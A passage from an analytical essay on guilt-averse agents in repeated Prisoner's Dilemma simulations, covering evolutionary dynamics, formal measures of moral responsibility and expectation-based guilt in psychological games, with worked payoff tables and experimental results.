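Two agents with κ = 3 recover from a mixed start, since 1/3 + 1/3 is below 1, but two agents with κ = 1.5 end up defecting. A very sensitive agent can make up for a less sensitive partner. If one agent has κ = 10, κ = 1.2 is enough for the other.

Two highly sensitive agents should therefore cooperate in about three-quarters of runs and defect in the rest. The chance that a given pair would cooperate in all 20 runs is about 0.3%, and the population contains thousands of such pairs. The reported lack of variation does not fit a random first move followed by fictitious play.

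The paper's description of the starting conditions does not resolve this, because it mentions an empty history and a blind first move but no initial belief. Agents may have begun with a fixed expectation, for instance that a new partner is as likely to cooperate as to defect, and chosen a best response to it, which would remove nearly all the randomness. Gaudou and colleagues may instead have looked only at broad patterns, since they describe their diagram of the Rawlsian results as schematic.

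The starting conditions have a large effect on what guilt is worth. From the rules, one can calculate what agents would earn per round in this population once every pair has settled down:

| κ | Random first move | First move is a best response to p = 1/2 | Everyone cooperates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
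| 10 | 1.68 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

The first two columns of payoffs match the reported pattern, in which earnings rise with κ and then level off. In the last column, any κ above 1/2 gives the same payoff, so extra sensitivity helps only if some pairs start badly. If everyone defected first, nobody would ever cooperate and every agent would earn 1.

With random first moves, even the most sensitive Rawlsian agent earns less than the 1.79 that an exploited utilitarian cooperator averages in a similar population. The utilitarian cooperators earn less than the selfish agents around them, but they never get stuck in mutual defection with each other, and few of the agents they meet are defectors. Whether this comparison favours the Rawlsian standard depends on whether one judges agents relative to their neighbours or by how well off they are.

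### Which sensitivities survive

Lorini and Mühlenbernd added evolution in a 2015 conference paper, which they extended in a 2018 journal article. They used only the Rawlsian standard. According to Lorini's slides, an agent's κ correlated positively with its long-term gain in the learning model. When the researchers combined learning with replicator dynamics, evolution selected relatively high values of κ.

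*Guilt, Games, and Evolution* explains replicator dynamics as the assumption that strategies tend to spread if they do better than average and die out if they do worse. The share x of the population using a strategy grows at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so cooperation disappears.

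Lorini and Mühlenbernd instead applied the dynamics to a "meta-game", which describes in one step what happens when two agents play many rounds and learn by fictitious play. Success in the meta-game depends on the whole history of a pair. A small version shows how this can favour guilt. Suppose there are only two types, selfish agents with κ = 0 and sensitive agents with κ = 10, and any two agents meet 50 times under the rules of the 2013 simulation. Their average total payoffs are:

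| Type | Against a sensitive agent | Against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 87 | 49.5 |
| Selfish | 52.5 | 50.5 |

A sensitive agent loses a little to a selfish one before it learns to defect, but gains a great deal from playing other sensitive agents. The meta-game is therefore an assurance game too. Sensitive agents earn less than selfish ones and die out if they start at 1% of the population, but earn more and take over if they start at 5%. Gaudou and colleagues had left open what share of guilt-averse agents is needed to sustain cooperation. In this version, the threshold is only about 2.8%.

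The tipping point rises quickly as agents meet less often. With n meetings it is 4/(3n − 8), which gives 18% for ten meetings. With four or fewer meetings, sensitive agents can never catch up. This agrees with one of the 2018 article's two main findings, that great sensitivity to the norm is advantageous in the long term "when agents have the time to converge to mutual cooperation".

It also suggests why evolution would favour relatively high values over those just above 1/2. Two agents with κ = 1 would average only 63 against each other instead of 87, because they cannot recover when only one of them cooperates in the first round.

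The other finding is harder to explain with this small version. Lorini and Mühlenbernd report that cooperativeness and norm sensitivity can evolve together in a population that at first contains only defectors. Among selfish agents, a lone sensitive agent would earn 49.5 per partner while the others earned 50.5, so selection would remove it. But defectors can also have high κ. Two such agents who both start by defecting will go on defecting without guilt, since neither could have raised the lowest payoff. They earn the same as selfish defectors, so high sensitivity could spread by chance before anyone cooperates. If an agent then tried cooperating, partners with κ above 2 could respond. This could explain the result, though their model may produce it differently.

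A small group of sensitive agents would also have a better chance if its members met each other more often than under random pairing. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) studies this kind of question by simulating guilt in populations with different structures. Its agents also play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but their guilt follows a norm violation and leads them to correct themselves, whereas agents in Lorini's model anticipate guilt and act to avoid it.

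### Other ways of learning

Fictitious play gives every past round the same weight. If agents instead assumed that their partner would repeat its last move, any agent with κ above 1/2 would play tit for tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. Two such agents who began with one cooperating and one defecting would swap roles every round and average 1.5 each. An agent with κ = 10 would behave exactly like one with κ = 0.6, so evolution would not favor high values over moderate ones.

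Keeping a separate record of each partner matters even more. Gaudou and colleagues suggested, as a topic for later work, giving agents a sense of the general trend in the population. If every agent knew only the overall rate of cooperation, then starting from random moves in the 2013 population, the rate would rise until everyone with a κ above 1/2 cooperated, which is 95 of the 101 agents. The sensitive agents, unable to single out the selfish ones, would then earn 1.88 per round, while the selfish ones would earn 2.90. Guilt based on the worst-off would lower the sensitive agents' payoffs as much as guilt based on the sum.

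The selfish agents in these simulations are also rather naive. They look only one round ahead, so they defect every time and soon lose their partner's cooperation. A selfish agent that understood fictitious play could do much better by cooperating just often enough to keep its partner's p above the required level. Against κ = 10, it would need to cooperate in about 37% of rounds. It would average about 2.63 and its partner about 0.73, which is less than the 1 the partner would get from mutual defection. Against κ = 1, it would have to cooperate in two-thirds of rounds, and the partner would average 1.33. Any agent with κ above 2 would lose by trusting such a player, so the sensitivities that do best against naive partners are also the most vulnerable to this strategy.

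People seem to look further ahead than fictitious play assumes. In experiments, pairs who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly often settle on mutual cooperation, whereas fictitious play with selfish preferences predicts mutual defection. Guilt could explain the difference, but so could a wish to keep a profitable partner.

### Other games

How much guilt an agent needs depends on the payoffs, so the same value of κ can have different effects in different games. With S = 0, cooperating with a cooperator is a best response when κ ≥ (T − R)/R. Raising the temptation T from 3 to 10 raises the minimum κ from 1/2 to 4. Recovery from a mixed start also depends on the punishment P. Two equally sensitive agents recover if κ is greater than T/(R − P) − 1, which is 2 with the usual payoffs but 5 if mutual defection gives each agent 1.5.

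In some games the advantage of guilt disappears. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, as when two drivers race towards each other and neither swerves. Let the payoffs be 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for mutual defection. If Column defects, Row raises the lower of the two players' payoffs from 0 to 1 by cooperating.

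| Row | Column | Row's payoff | Lowest payoff | Row's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 1 | 3 − κ |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | −κ |

Once κ exceeds 1, a Rawlsian agent in Chicken cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. A selfish partner learns this and defects, earning 3 in every round while the Rawlsian agent earns 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a defector both protects Row and raises the lowest payoff. The success of Rawlsian guilt in the simulations depends on defection having both effects.

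Researchers have begun to test moral agents in more than one game. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares learning agents with different moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* uses a bargaining game in which players demand shares of a resource. As in Lorini and Mühlenbernd's work, preferences guide what agents do, while material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Torsell finds that aversion to inequality can survive competition with selfishness, and that letting agents learn within a generation changes how the population evolves. This gives some support to the idea that concern for fairness can last outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, though aversion to inequality differs from concern for the worst-off.

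## Whether the guilt formula tracks responsibility

The guilt formula includes the gap between the best ideality an agent could have reached and the actual one. Lorini and Mühlenbernd interpret this gap as the agent's degree of responsibility. This fits the 2017 slides, in which Lorini describes guilt and reproach as emotions that people feel because they hold themselves or others responsible. If this interpretation is right, an agent that avoids guilt also avoids being responsible for harm to the worst-off. But the Prisoner's Dilemma gives some reason to doubt this interpretation.

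### Who feels guilty

The table shows each player's guilt when ideality is the lowest payoff and when it is the sum.

| Row | Column | Row's guilt (lowest payoff) | Column's guilt (lowest payoff) | Row's guilt (sum) | Column's guilt (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | κ | 2κ | 0 | κ |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | κ | κ |

After mutual defection, neither Rawlsian player feels guilty, because cooperating alone would have lowered the minimum payoff. The absence of guilt is defensible as a judgement about each player's choice given the other's. It is harder to defend as a judgement about what the two players did together, since each would have received 2 instead of 1 if both had cooperated.

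If ideality is the sum of the players' payoffs, both defectors feel guilty, since defecting always lowers the total. This seems too demanding, because Row feels guilty for refusing to let a defector exploit it.

The formula gives a stranger result when only one player defects. The exploited cooperator feels half as much Rawlsian guilt as the defector, because the lowest payoff would have been 1 if it had defected too. Defecting would have helped only the cooperator, so regret seems a better name than guilt for what it feels after trusting the wrong player. One could argue that an impartial agent should care about its own welfare as much as anyone else's. That is a good reason to think the outcome is bad, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to call the feeling guilt.

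### The ability to do otherwise

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 to reject it. In his counterexample, a man decides to do something and does it. Unknown to him, someone else was ready to make him do it if he showed any sign of deciding differently, but never had to intervene. The man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons.

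Frankfurt's objection also applies to the guilt formula. Suppose someone would have forced Column to defect, but Column gladly exploits Row unprompted. Defecting was Column's only strategy, so the gap is zero and Column feels no guilt. A defender of the principle could reply that guilt is unpleasant, and that nobody should suffer for something they could not avoid.

Computer scientists often interpret "could have done otherwise" strictly. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call an agent counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They illustrate this with two factories that can dump pollutant into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Suppose both factories dump everything they have:

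| Factory A has | Factory B has | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A only |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither |

In the first case, A could have saved the fish by keeping its pollutant, but B could not. In the second, either could have saved them. In the third, neither could, because each factory had enough pollutant to kill the fish on its own. The third case is a responsibility gap, a bad outcome for which no individual agent counts as responsible.

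The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the third case if the bad outcome is a lowest payoff below 2. Either player can cause this outcome by defecting, and neither can rule it out. Neither player can guarantee that nobody gets 0 either, because someone does whenever their choices differ. No player is therefore counterfactually responsible for a low minimum in the simultaneous game. The guilt formula does not measure counterfactual responsibility in this strict sense, because it uses the best ideality an agent could reach given the other's actual choice. If it used the best ideality an agent could guarantee, its agents would never feel guilty and would always defect.

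The strict definition can also single out a victim. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. The paper assumes that the lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did. The uncle is then the only person counterfactually responsible, because he could have driven on. Like the exploited cooperator, he acted reasonably, and the fact that he could have avoided the harm by acting differently does not show that he was to blame.

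### Closing a responsibility gap

Making the agents move in order can shrink a responsibility gap. Suppose factory A moves first and factory B sees its choice. If A keeps its 20 kg, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps. But if A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, so nobody is counterfactually responsible. Give-way signs at road junctions similarly settle who must respond to whom.

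Suppose Row moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row cooperates and Column then defects, Column alone is responsible for the low minimum, as most people would probably say. If Row defects, nobody is responsible for failing to reach 2. If Column responds to Row's defection by cooperating, Column is responsible for somebody getting 0, because it could have secured 1 for both by defecting. The exploited cooperator's guilt makes more sense here, since Column knew that Row had defected.

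Group responsibility can cover the remaining case. The usual approach assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome by acting together. After mutual defection in the simultaneous game, that group consists of both players. Gaudou and colleagues define strategies for groups, but their guilt formula compares only a single player's strategies. A version that compared the pair's joint strategies would give the pair a gap of 1 after mutual defection.

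However, a group's responsibility does not determine what any member should feel. Each member can blame the others, which Jiang and Naumov call a "circle of blame". When only one player defects, the smallest group that could have guaranteed a better result also consists of both players, so the exploited cooperator shares responsibility with the defector.

Higher-order responsibility identifies individuals instead. An agent is second-order responsible if it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not fall into a responsibility gap. When A moves first and both factories have 20 kg of pollutant, A is second-order responsible if it dumps, because if it had kept its pollutant, B would have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov compare this to a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but if the chair assigned no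 one, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

An example with three factories, each holding 20 kg of pollutant, shows how this differs from group responsibility. Suppose A keeps its pollutant, and then B and C dump theirs. The smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C. Only B is second-order responsible, because if B had held back, C would have been responsible for whatever happened next.

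In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row moves first and defects, Row is likewise second-order responsible for the failure to reach 2. This does not carry over to the simultaneous game, because Column might still defect when Row cooperates, and then nobody would be counterfactually responsible for the result.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed order, some agent is always responsible at order n or lower. They also prove that checking whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be stated with 2d + 1 alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", starting with "for all". For d = 1, the question has three blocks: for all combinations of actions that lead to a bad outcome, is there an agent with an action that would have prevented it for all later actions of the others?

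Their other paper is about diffusion of responsibility, in which more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Checking that a decision procedure never has a gap is Π₃-complete, while checking that it never has diffusion is Π₂-complete. Surprisingly, checking that it never has either is also only Π₂-complete.

These results apply when a short logical formula describes the decision procedure. Someone with a complete tree of the possible outcomes can check for gaps in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents. The check is trivial for a game with four outcomes but could be impractical for a large fleet of vehicles.

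### Holding the others' choices fixed

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, define a weaker kind of responsibility that fits the guilt formula much better. A group is causally responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else's strategies stayed the same, and no smaller part of the group could have done so. They prove that this corresponds to the "but-for" test, under which an agent's action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

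In one example, two people each choose a side of a coin, and the bad event is choosing different sides. Either could have prevented it by choosing the other side, so each is causally responsible, though neither knew this at the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, somebody gets 0 exactly when the players choose differently. The exploited cooperator and the defector are therefore both causally responsible for that outcome, just as both feel Rawlsian guilt.

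The definitions imply an exact match if one considers each level of the lowest payoff separately:

- **One-sided defection.** The lowest payoff is 0, so it misses levels 1 and 2. The defector could have reached both by cooperating, which gives a gap of 2. The cooperator could have reached only level 1 by defecting, which gives a gap of 1.
- **Mutual defection.** The lowest payoff is 1, so it misses only level 2. Neither player could have reached level 2 alone, so both gaps are 0.

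The gap in the guilt formula is therefore the number of levels by which the agent alone could have raised the outcome, given what the others did. Lorini and Mühlenbernd's reading is right if "responsibility" means individual causal responsibility in this sense.

The but-for test has a well-known weakness when several people each do enough to cause the harm. Baier and colleagues imagine two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, without knowing about each other. If either had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the victim. Baier and colleagues would still hold both responsible, which their definition allows by treating the two as a group. The guilt formula considers only individuals, so if ideality measured whether the victim survived, neither assassin would feel guilty.

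Mutual defection resembles this case, since either player's defection alone keeps the lowest payoff below 2. But Row has an excuse that an assassin lacks, because cooperating alone would have left Row with 0, while an assassin who held fire would have made nobody worse off. The formula assigns zero guilt in both cases, which seems about right for a player who defects out of fear but badly wrong for an assassin.

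### Dividing responsibility

Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, to divide a group's responsibility among its members. The method adds members to the group one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each member the average of what that member adds.

This method gives different figures from the guilt formula when applied to the lowest payoff. When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector could have raised the lowest payoff by 2 on its own, the cooperator by 1, and the two together by 2. If the defector is counted first, it adds 2 and the cooperator adds nothing. If the cooperator is counted first, each adds 1. The averages over the two orders are 1.5 for the defector and 0.5 for the cooperator.

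| Outcome | Possible joint improvement | Gaps in the guilt formula | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided defection | 2 | Defector 2, cooperator 1 | Defector 1.5, cooperator 0.5 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each |

The Shapley shares always add up to the improvement the players could have made together. The gaps in the guilt formula add up to more than that improvement after one-sided defection and less than it after mutual defection.

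Psychological evidence gives some support to assigning each defector a share. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2014), in *Attributing responsibility*, found that people consider both whether someone's contribution made a difference and how close it came to making one. After mutual defection, Row's cooperation would have made a difference with just one change by Column.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends this approach to outcomes that depend on chance. In the paper's example, two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they tried to brake, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

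Even if both had tried to stop, they would have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. This leaves 0.88 to divide between them. To measure what a vehicle adds, Mu and Najib assume that any vehicle not yet in the group does its best to prevent the crash:

1. If only the first vehicle refuses to brake, the crash probability is 0.6. Its refusal adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 when it joins first.
2. If only the second refuses, the probability is 0.2. The first vehicle's refusal then raises this to 1, which adds 0.8.
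3. The average of 0.48 and 0.8 is 0.64, which is the first vehicle's degree of responsibility. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24.

The first vehicle bears more responsibility because it had a better chance of stopping. This is plausible for two vehicles that both chose not to brake, but it means an owner can reduce a vehicle's share by fitting worse brakes. Mu and Najib say they do not aim to formalize moral responsibility, and a moral theory would presumably also hold the owner responsible for the brakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their method gives the same shares as Baier and colleagues' causal measure.

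Mu and Najib also model agents that trade off their expected reward against their degree of responsibility, much as guilt-dependent utility trades off payoff against guilt. Using the Shapley shares in the guilt formula would change a Rawlsian agent's behaviour. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 from cooperating and 3 − 1.5κ from defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5κ from cooperating and 1 − 0.5κ from defecting. Row therefore cooperates when it thinks Column will cooperate with probability p ≥ 2/(3κ).

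This greatly changes how sensitive agents behave. With κ = 10, the original formula requires p to be at least 11/30, but the Shapley version requires only 1/15. Against a defector, Row would feel the same guilt whatever it did, so guilt would no longer give it a reason to protect itself. Dividing responsibility more evenly would therefore make the agent much easier to exploit.

### How much an agent must sacrifice

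None of these measures accounts for what someone would have had to sacrifice to do better. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) starts from a case in Foshan, China, in 2011, when eighteen people passed a two-year-old girl who had been hit by a van before anyone helped her. Some people defended passers-by in similar cases because helpers risked having to pay the victim's medical bills. A court had ordered a man in Nanjing to pay 40% of an old woman's medical costs after he took her to hospital.

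Cao and Naumov adopt the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that people deserve less blame for failing to prevent something if preventing it would have required a greater sacrifice. In their logic, a group is blameable for an outcome with degree s if the outcome happened and the group could have been certain to prevent it by sacrificing at most s in total. A higher s therefore means less blame. In a simplified version of the Foshan case, helping costs 1,000 yuan and either of the first two passers-by could save the girl, so each is blameable with degree 1,000. A third arrives too late to save her and is not blameable.

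In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Neither player alone can guarantee a lowest payoff of 2, so only the pair is blameable for missing it, with degree 2. This makes mutual cooperation look like a sacrifice, even though both players would be better off than under mutual defection. The logic counts what each player's action takes from their own payoff, but not what the other player's action adds to it.

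The guilt formula keeps the other player's choice fixed, which creates a different problem. After one-sided defection, the defector could have raised the minimum payoff only by giving up 1, while the exploited cooperator could have raised it by defecting and would have gained 1. Adding Kagan's idea that a smaller sacrifice means more blame would make the formula's treatment of the cooperator worse, because the cooperator would have less of an excuse than the defector.

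The idea is more useful when the temptation changes. If T rises from 3 to 10, cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 8 instead of 1, but the guilt from defecting remains 2κ. An agent with κ = 1 would cooperate when T = 3 and defect when T = 10. On Kagan's view, it should also blame itself less for defecting when T = 10 than when T = 3, but the formula assigns the same guilt to both.

A designer who wanted to include sacrifice would also have to decide how to measure it. Cao and Naumov describe someone who is about to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child when he passes the girl. Helping her would cost him no more than the wheelchair, so the extra cost is zero, but his child would go without one. They think the full cost is probably the better measure here. The extra cost is better for a company that skips a cheap safety measure, because it shows how little more the company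 would have had to spend.

### Knowledge and intention

Row's guilt after being exploited depends on something it could not have known when it chose. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) develops a logic that can represent this, since it distinguishes what an agent knows before choosing, after choosing but before learning the others' choices, and after all the choices are public. The logic extends STIT logic to analyse guilt and pride about one's own actions, moral approval and disapproval of other people's, and collective guilt.

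In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Row who has just cooperated knows only that the lowest payoff will be 0 or 2. If Column defected, Row learns that defecting would have been better for the worst-off only when Column's choice becomes public. A Row who has just defected already knows that the lowest payoff cannot be 2. Baier and colleagues make a related distinction between causal and strategic responsibility. A group is strategically responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented it given what it knew. When one player defects and the other cooperates, each is causally responsible for somebody getting 0, but only the pair is strategically responsible.

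A simple change to the formula would take Row's beliefs into account by making guilt depend on the expected lowest payoff, which is 2p if Row cooperates and 1 − p if it defects. With p = 0.8, these are 1.6 and 0.2. Row then feels no guilt for cooperating, even if Column exploits it, but feels guilt of 1.4κ for defecting, even if Column also defects. A designer could remove the trusting cooperator's guilt this way without changing Row's choices, because the maximum in the formula is still the same for both strategies.

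The drawback is that Row could excuse itself by expecting the worst of Column. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, reject this kind of excuse. They argue that because other people have free will, someone's beliefs about what others will do may affect how responsible that person feels, but should not affect how responsible an ideal judge considers that person. In one of their examples, someone throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person has already broken it. Heitzig and Hiller would assign the thrower full responsibility, since for all the thrower knew, the window was intact. Row is in a similar position if it defects without knowing Column's choice, because its defection might be what prevents mutual cooperation.

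This objection is stronger when Row has no evidence about Column than when Row has watched Column defect fifty times. If Row had to ignore that record, it would have to either keep exposing itself to exploitation or feel guilty for stopping. Rawlsian agents do well in simulations because they learn from such records, so a designer has a practical reason to let evidence about others count.

Responsibility also depends on intention. Row might defect because it fears exploitation or because it hopes to exploit Column. If Column also defects, the formula gives Row zero guilt in either case. In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) distinguish between causing an outcome, causing it knowingly and causing it intentionally. When an agent ought to have acted otherwise, they assign the least blame if it neither knew nor intended what it was doing, somewhat more if it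 intended it without knowing, more still if it knew without intending it, and the most if it both knew and intended it.

Their logic can express that only the greedy Row intended Column to end up with nothing. But its grades of blame apply to what an agent brought about or failed to prevent, and the greedy Row's attempt failed because Column also defected. To blame the greedy Row more than the frightened one, a designer would need a separate rule for attempts and a way to find out which outcome the agent intended.

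## Guilt and fairness that depend on expectations

The Rawlsian guilt formula does not include the other player's expectations. Yet people often feel guilty for disappointing someone, and feel worse the more that person was counting on them. Economists have modelled this kind of guilt, and a related wish to keep fair agreements, by letting an agent's utility depend on beliefs.

### Psychological games

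Psychological games, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, extend ordinary games by letting each player's utility depend on what the players believe as well as on the outcome. Row's first-order beliefs are about what Column will do. Its second-order beliefs are about Column's first-order beliefs, such as how likely Column thinks Row is to cooperate.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, used this framework to define what they call simple guilt. Player i lets player j down if i's strategy leaves j with less money than j expected before play began:

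Dⱼ = max(0, what j expected − what j got)

Gᵢⱼ = Dⱼ − the smallest Dⱼ that i could have brought about, given the others' moves

uᵢ = mᵢ − the sum of θᵢⱼ × Gᵢⱼ over all other players j

Here mᵢ is i's own money and θᵢⱼ is i's sensitivity to guilt towards j. As in the Rawlsian formula, the subtraction in Gᵢⱼ means nobody feels guilty about what they could not have prevented. Since i cannot see what j expected, i uses its second-order beliefs to maximise the expected value of uᵢ.

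In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Column thinks Row will cooperate with probability q, and Row knows this. Column expects 2q if it cooperates and 1 + 2q if it defects. In either case, if Row defects, Column gets 2q less than it expected. Cooperating lowers Row's own payoff by 1, so Row cooperates when 2θq ≥ 1. If Column is certain that Row will cooperate, the threshold is θ = 1/2, the same as for Rawlsian guilt.

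The two kinds of guilt lead to different choices when Column defects. A Rawlsian Row defects too, but a Row that hates to disappoint others cooperates if Column expects it to. Guilt about disappointing others also removes one oddity of the Rawlsian formula, which makes an exploited cooperator feel guilty. The defector got 3 and has nothing to be disappointed about, so the cooperator feels no guilt.

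Guilt can also sustain a worse outcome, in which one player exploits the other. Suppose both players expect Row to defect and Column to cooperate. If Column defected instead, it would gain 1, but Row would get 1 instead of the 3 it expected, so Column would feel guilt of 2θ. Column therefore cooperates if θ is above 1/2. Row feels no guilt about defecting, because Column gets the 0 it expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that, in games without chance, sufficiently guilt-averse players can sustain any outcome if every other outcome would give at least one player less. Mutual cooperation and exploitation both meet this condition.

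Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define guilt from blame, in which a player dislikes being blamed for intending to let someone down. In their example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal it. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. If Cleo expects to keep her money, a lone thief with simple guilt has a utility of 2 − 2θ, so neither steals when θ is above 1. With guilt from blame, it matters whom Cleo suspects. She sees only that her money is gone, so she must consider at least one of the two no more than 50% likely to be the thief. Blame lowers that person's utility from stealing alone by at most θ. If θ is between 1 and 2, that person therefore gains by breaking an agreement not to steal.

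### A trust game

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) applied guilt aversion to a game between two players, A and B. A can stay out, which gives both $5, or go in, which leaves the decision to B. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10, and gives A $12 unless the die shows a 1, in which case A gets nothing. A gets $10 on average from a roll. The die also partly hides B's choice, because an A who gets nothing cannot tell whether B rolled.

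Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thought B was to roll. B then believes that A expected 10τ dollars. If B's sensitivity to guilt is γ, not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ to B and rolling is worth 10, so B rolls when γτ is above 0.4. This means B rolls if τ is above 0.4 when γ = 1, or above 0.8 when γ = 0.5, and never rolls when γ is below 0.4.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's general definition gives slightly less guilt, since A would have got nothing in one case out of six anyway, so the condition becomes γτ > 0.48. When τ = 1, this matches Rawlsian guilt, so in this game a Rawlsian agent treats everyone as if they trusted it completely. The two match because rolling raises the lower of the two payoffs from 0 to 10 in five cases out of six.

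A promise should therefore make no difference to a Rawlsian B, who already knows the payoffs. Charness and Dufwenberg make this point about all models in which people care only about the distribution of payoffs. But if B is guilt-averse, a promise to roll raises A's expectations, which raises τ and makes breaking the promise more painful for B.

### Testing promises

Charness and Dufwenberg had each pair of participants play the game once at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In some sessions B could first send A a written message in their own words, and in others A could write to B. B chose without knowing whether A had gone in. Afterwards, A guessed what share of B players had rolled, and B guessed the average guess of the A players who had gone in. Players earned $5 for a guess within five percentage points of the correct answer.

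| Payoff if A stays out | Messages | Pairs | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | None | 45 | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 each | From B | 42 | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 each | From A | 46 | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 each | None | 48 | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 each | From B | 49 | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B raised trust and cooperation in both versions, while messages from A had no significant effect. In every treatment, the B players who rolled had higher estimates of A's expectations than those who did not. For example, when B could write and the outside payoff was $5, those who rolled guessed 73% on average and those who did not guessed 45%.

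Promises seem to account for most of the effect. Of the 48 B players who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who could write but made no promise. But promises raised B players' guesses about A players' expectations only from 55% to 63% on average. A rough calculation from Charness and Dufwenberg's regression suggests that this rise would increase the share who rolled from 33% to only about 42%. Their measure may understate the change, because B players guessed the average expectation of all A players instead of the expectation of the person who had read their promise. Still, another motive could explain part of the gap between 42% and 79%.

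People may like to keep their word, whatever anyone expects. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues credit this explanation to Vanberg, who tested it in 2008 by switching some players' partners, so that a partner's expectations no longer depended on whether the player had made that partner a promise. His results favoured the explanation. Charness and Dufwenberg had argued against a fixed aversion to lying, partly because it would not explain why people with higher estimates of A's expectations roll more often. Players could be motivated both by a commitment to their word and by guilt about disappointing A. Concern for appearances is a less likely explanation, because *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a double-blind version of the experiment.

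### Rawls' sense of justice as a utility function

Rawls argued that people would comply with just institutions, even when they could gain by cheating, because they have a "sense of justice". People who know that their institutions are just, and see others upholding them, come to want to act on the same principles. He attributed this to a tendency to "answer in kind". This motive operates only after the veil of ignorance has lifted and people know who they are.

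Gianluca Grimalda and Lorenzo Sacconi turned this idea into a model of conformity preferences in 2005. In the model, players first agree on a fair principle behind a veil of ignorance, and nothing forces them to keep to it afterwards. Sacconi and Faillo (2008), in *Conformity, Reciprocity and the Sense of Justice*, give player i the utility

Vᵢ = Uᵢ + λᵢ × F(T)

where Uᵢ is the player's material payoff and λᵢ is the strength of their sense of justice (a different λ from Charness and Rabin's). T measures how fair an outcome is. F runs from 0 to 1 and, in their worked example, equals the product of two indices. One is i's own conformity:

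(T − lowest T that i could cause) / (highest T that i could cause − lowest T that i could cause)

Both extremes take the other player's expected move as given. The other index measures how much player i expects the other player to conform, given what i thinks the other player expects i to do. If either index is 0, the player gets only the material payoff.

### The Nash product

For T, Sacconi and his co-authors use the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. Nash used it to predict the outcome of bargaining. If two people divide 12 units and both would get nothing without an agreement, the product is highest at 6 each, which also maximises the minimum. If one of them would get 4 without an agreement, the product is highest when that person gets 8 and the other gets 4, but maximising the minimum still gives 6 each.

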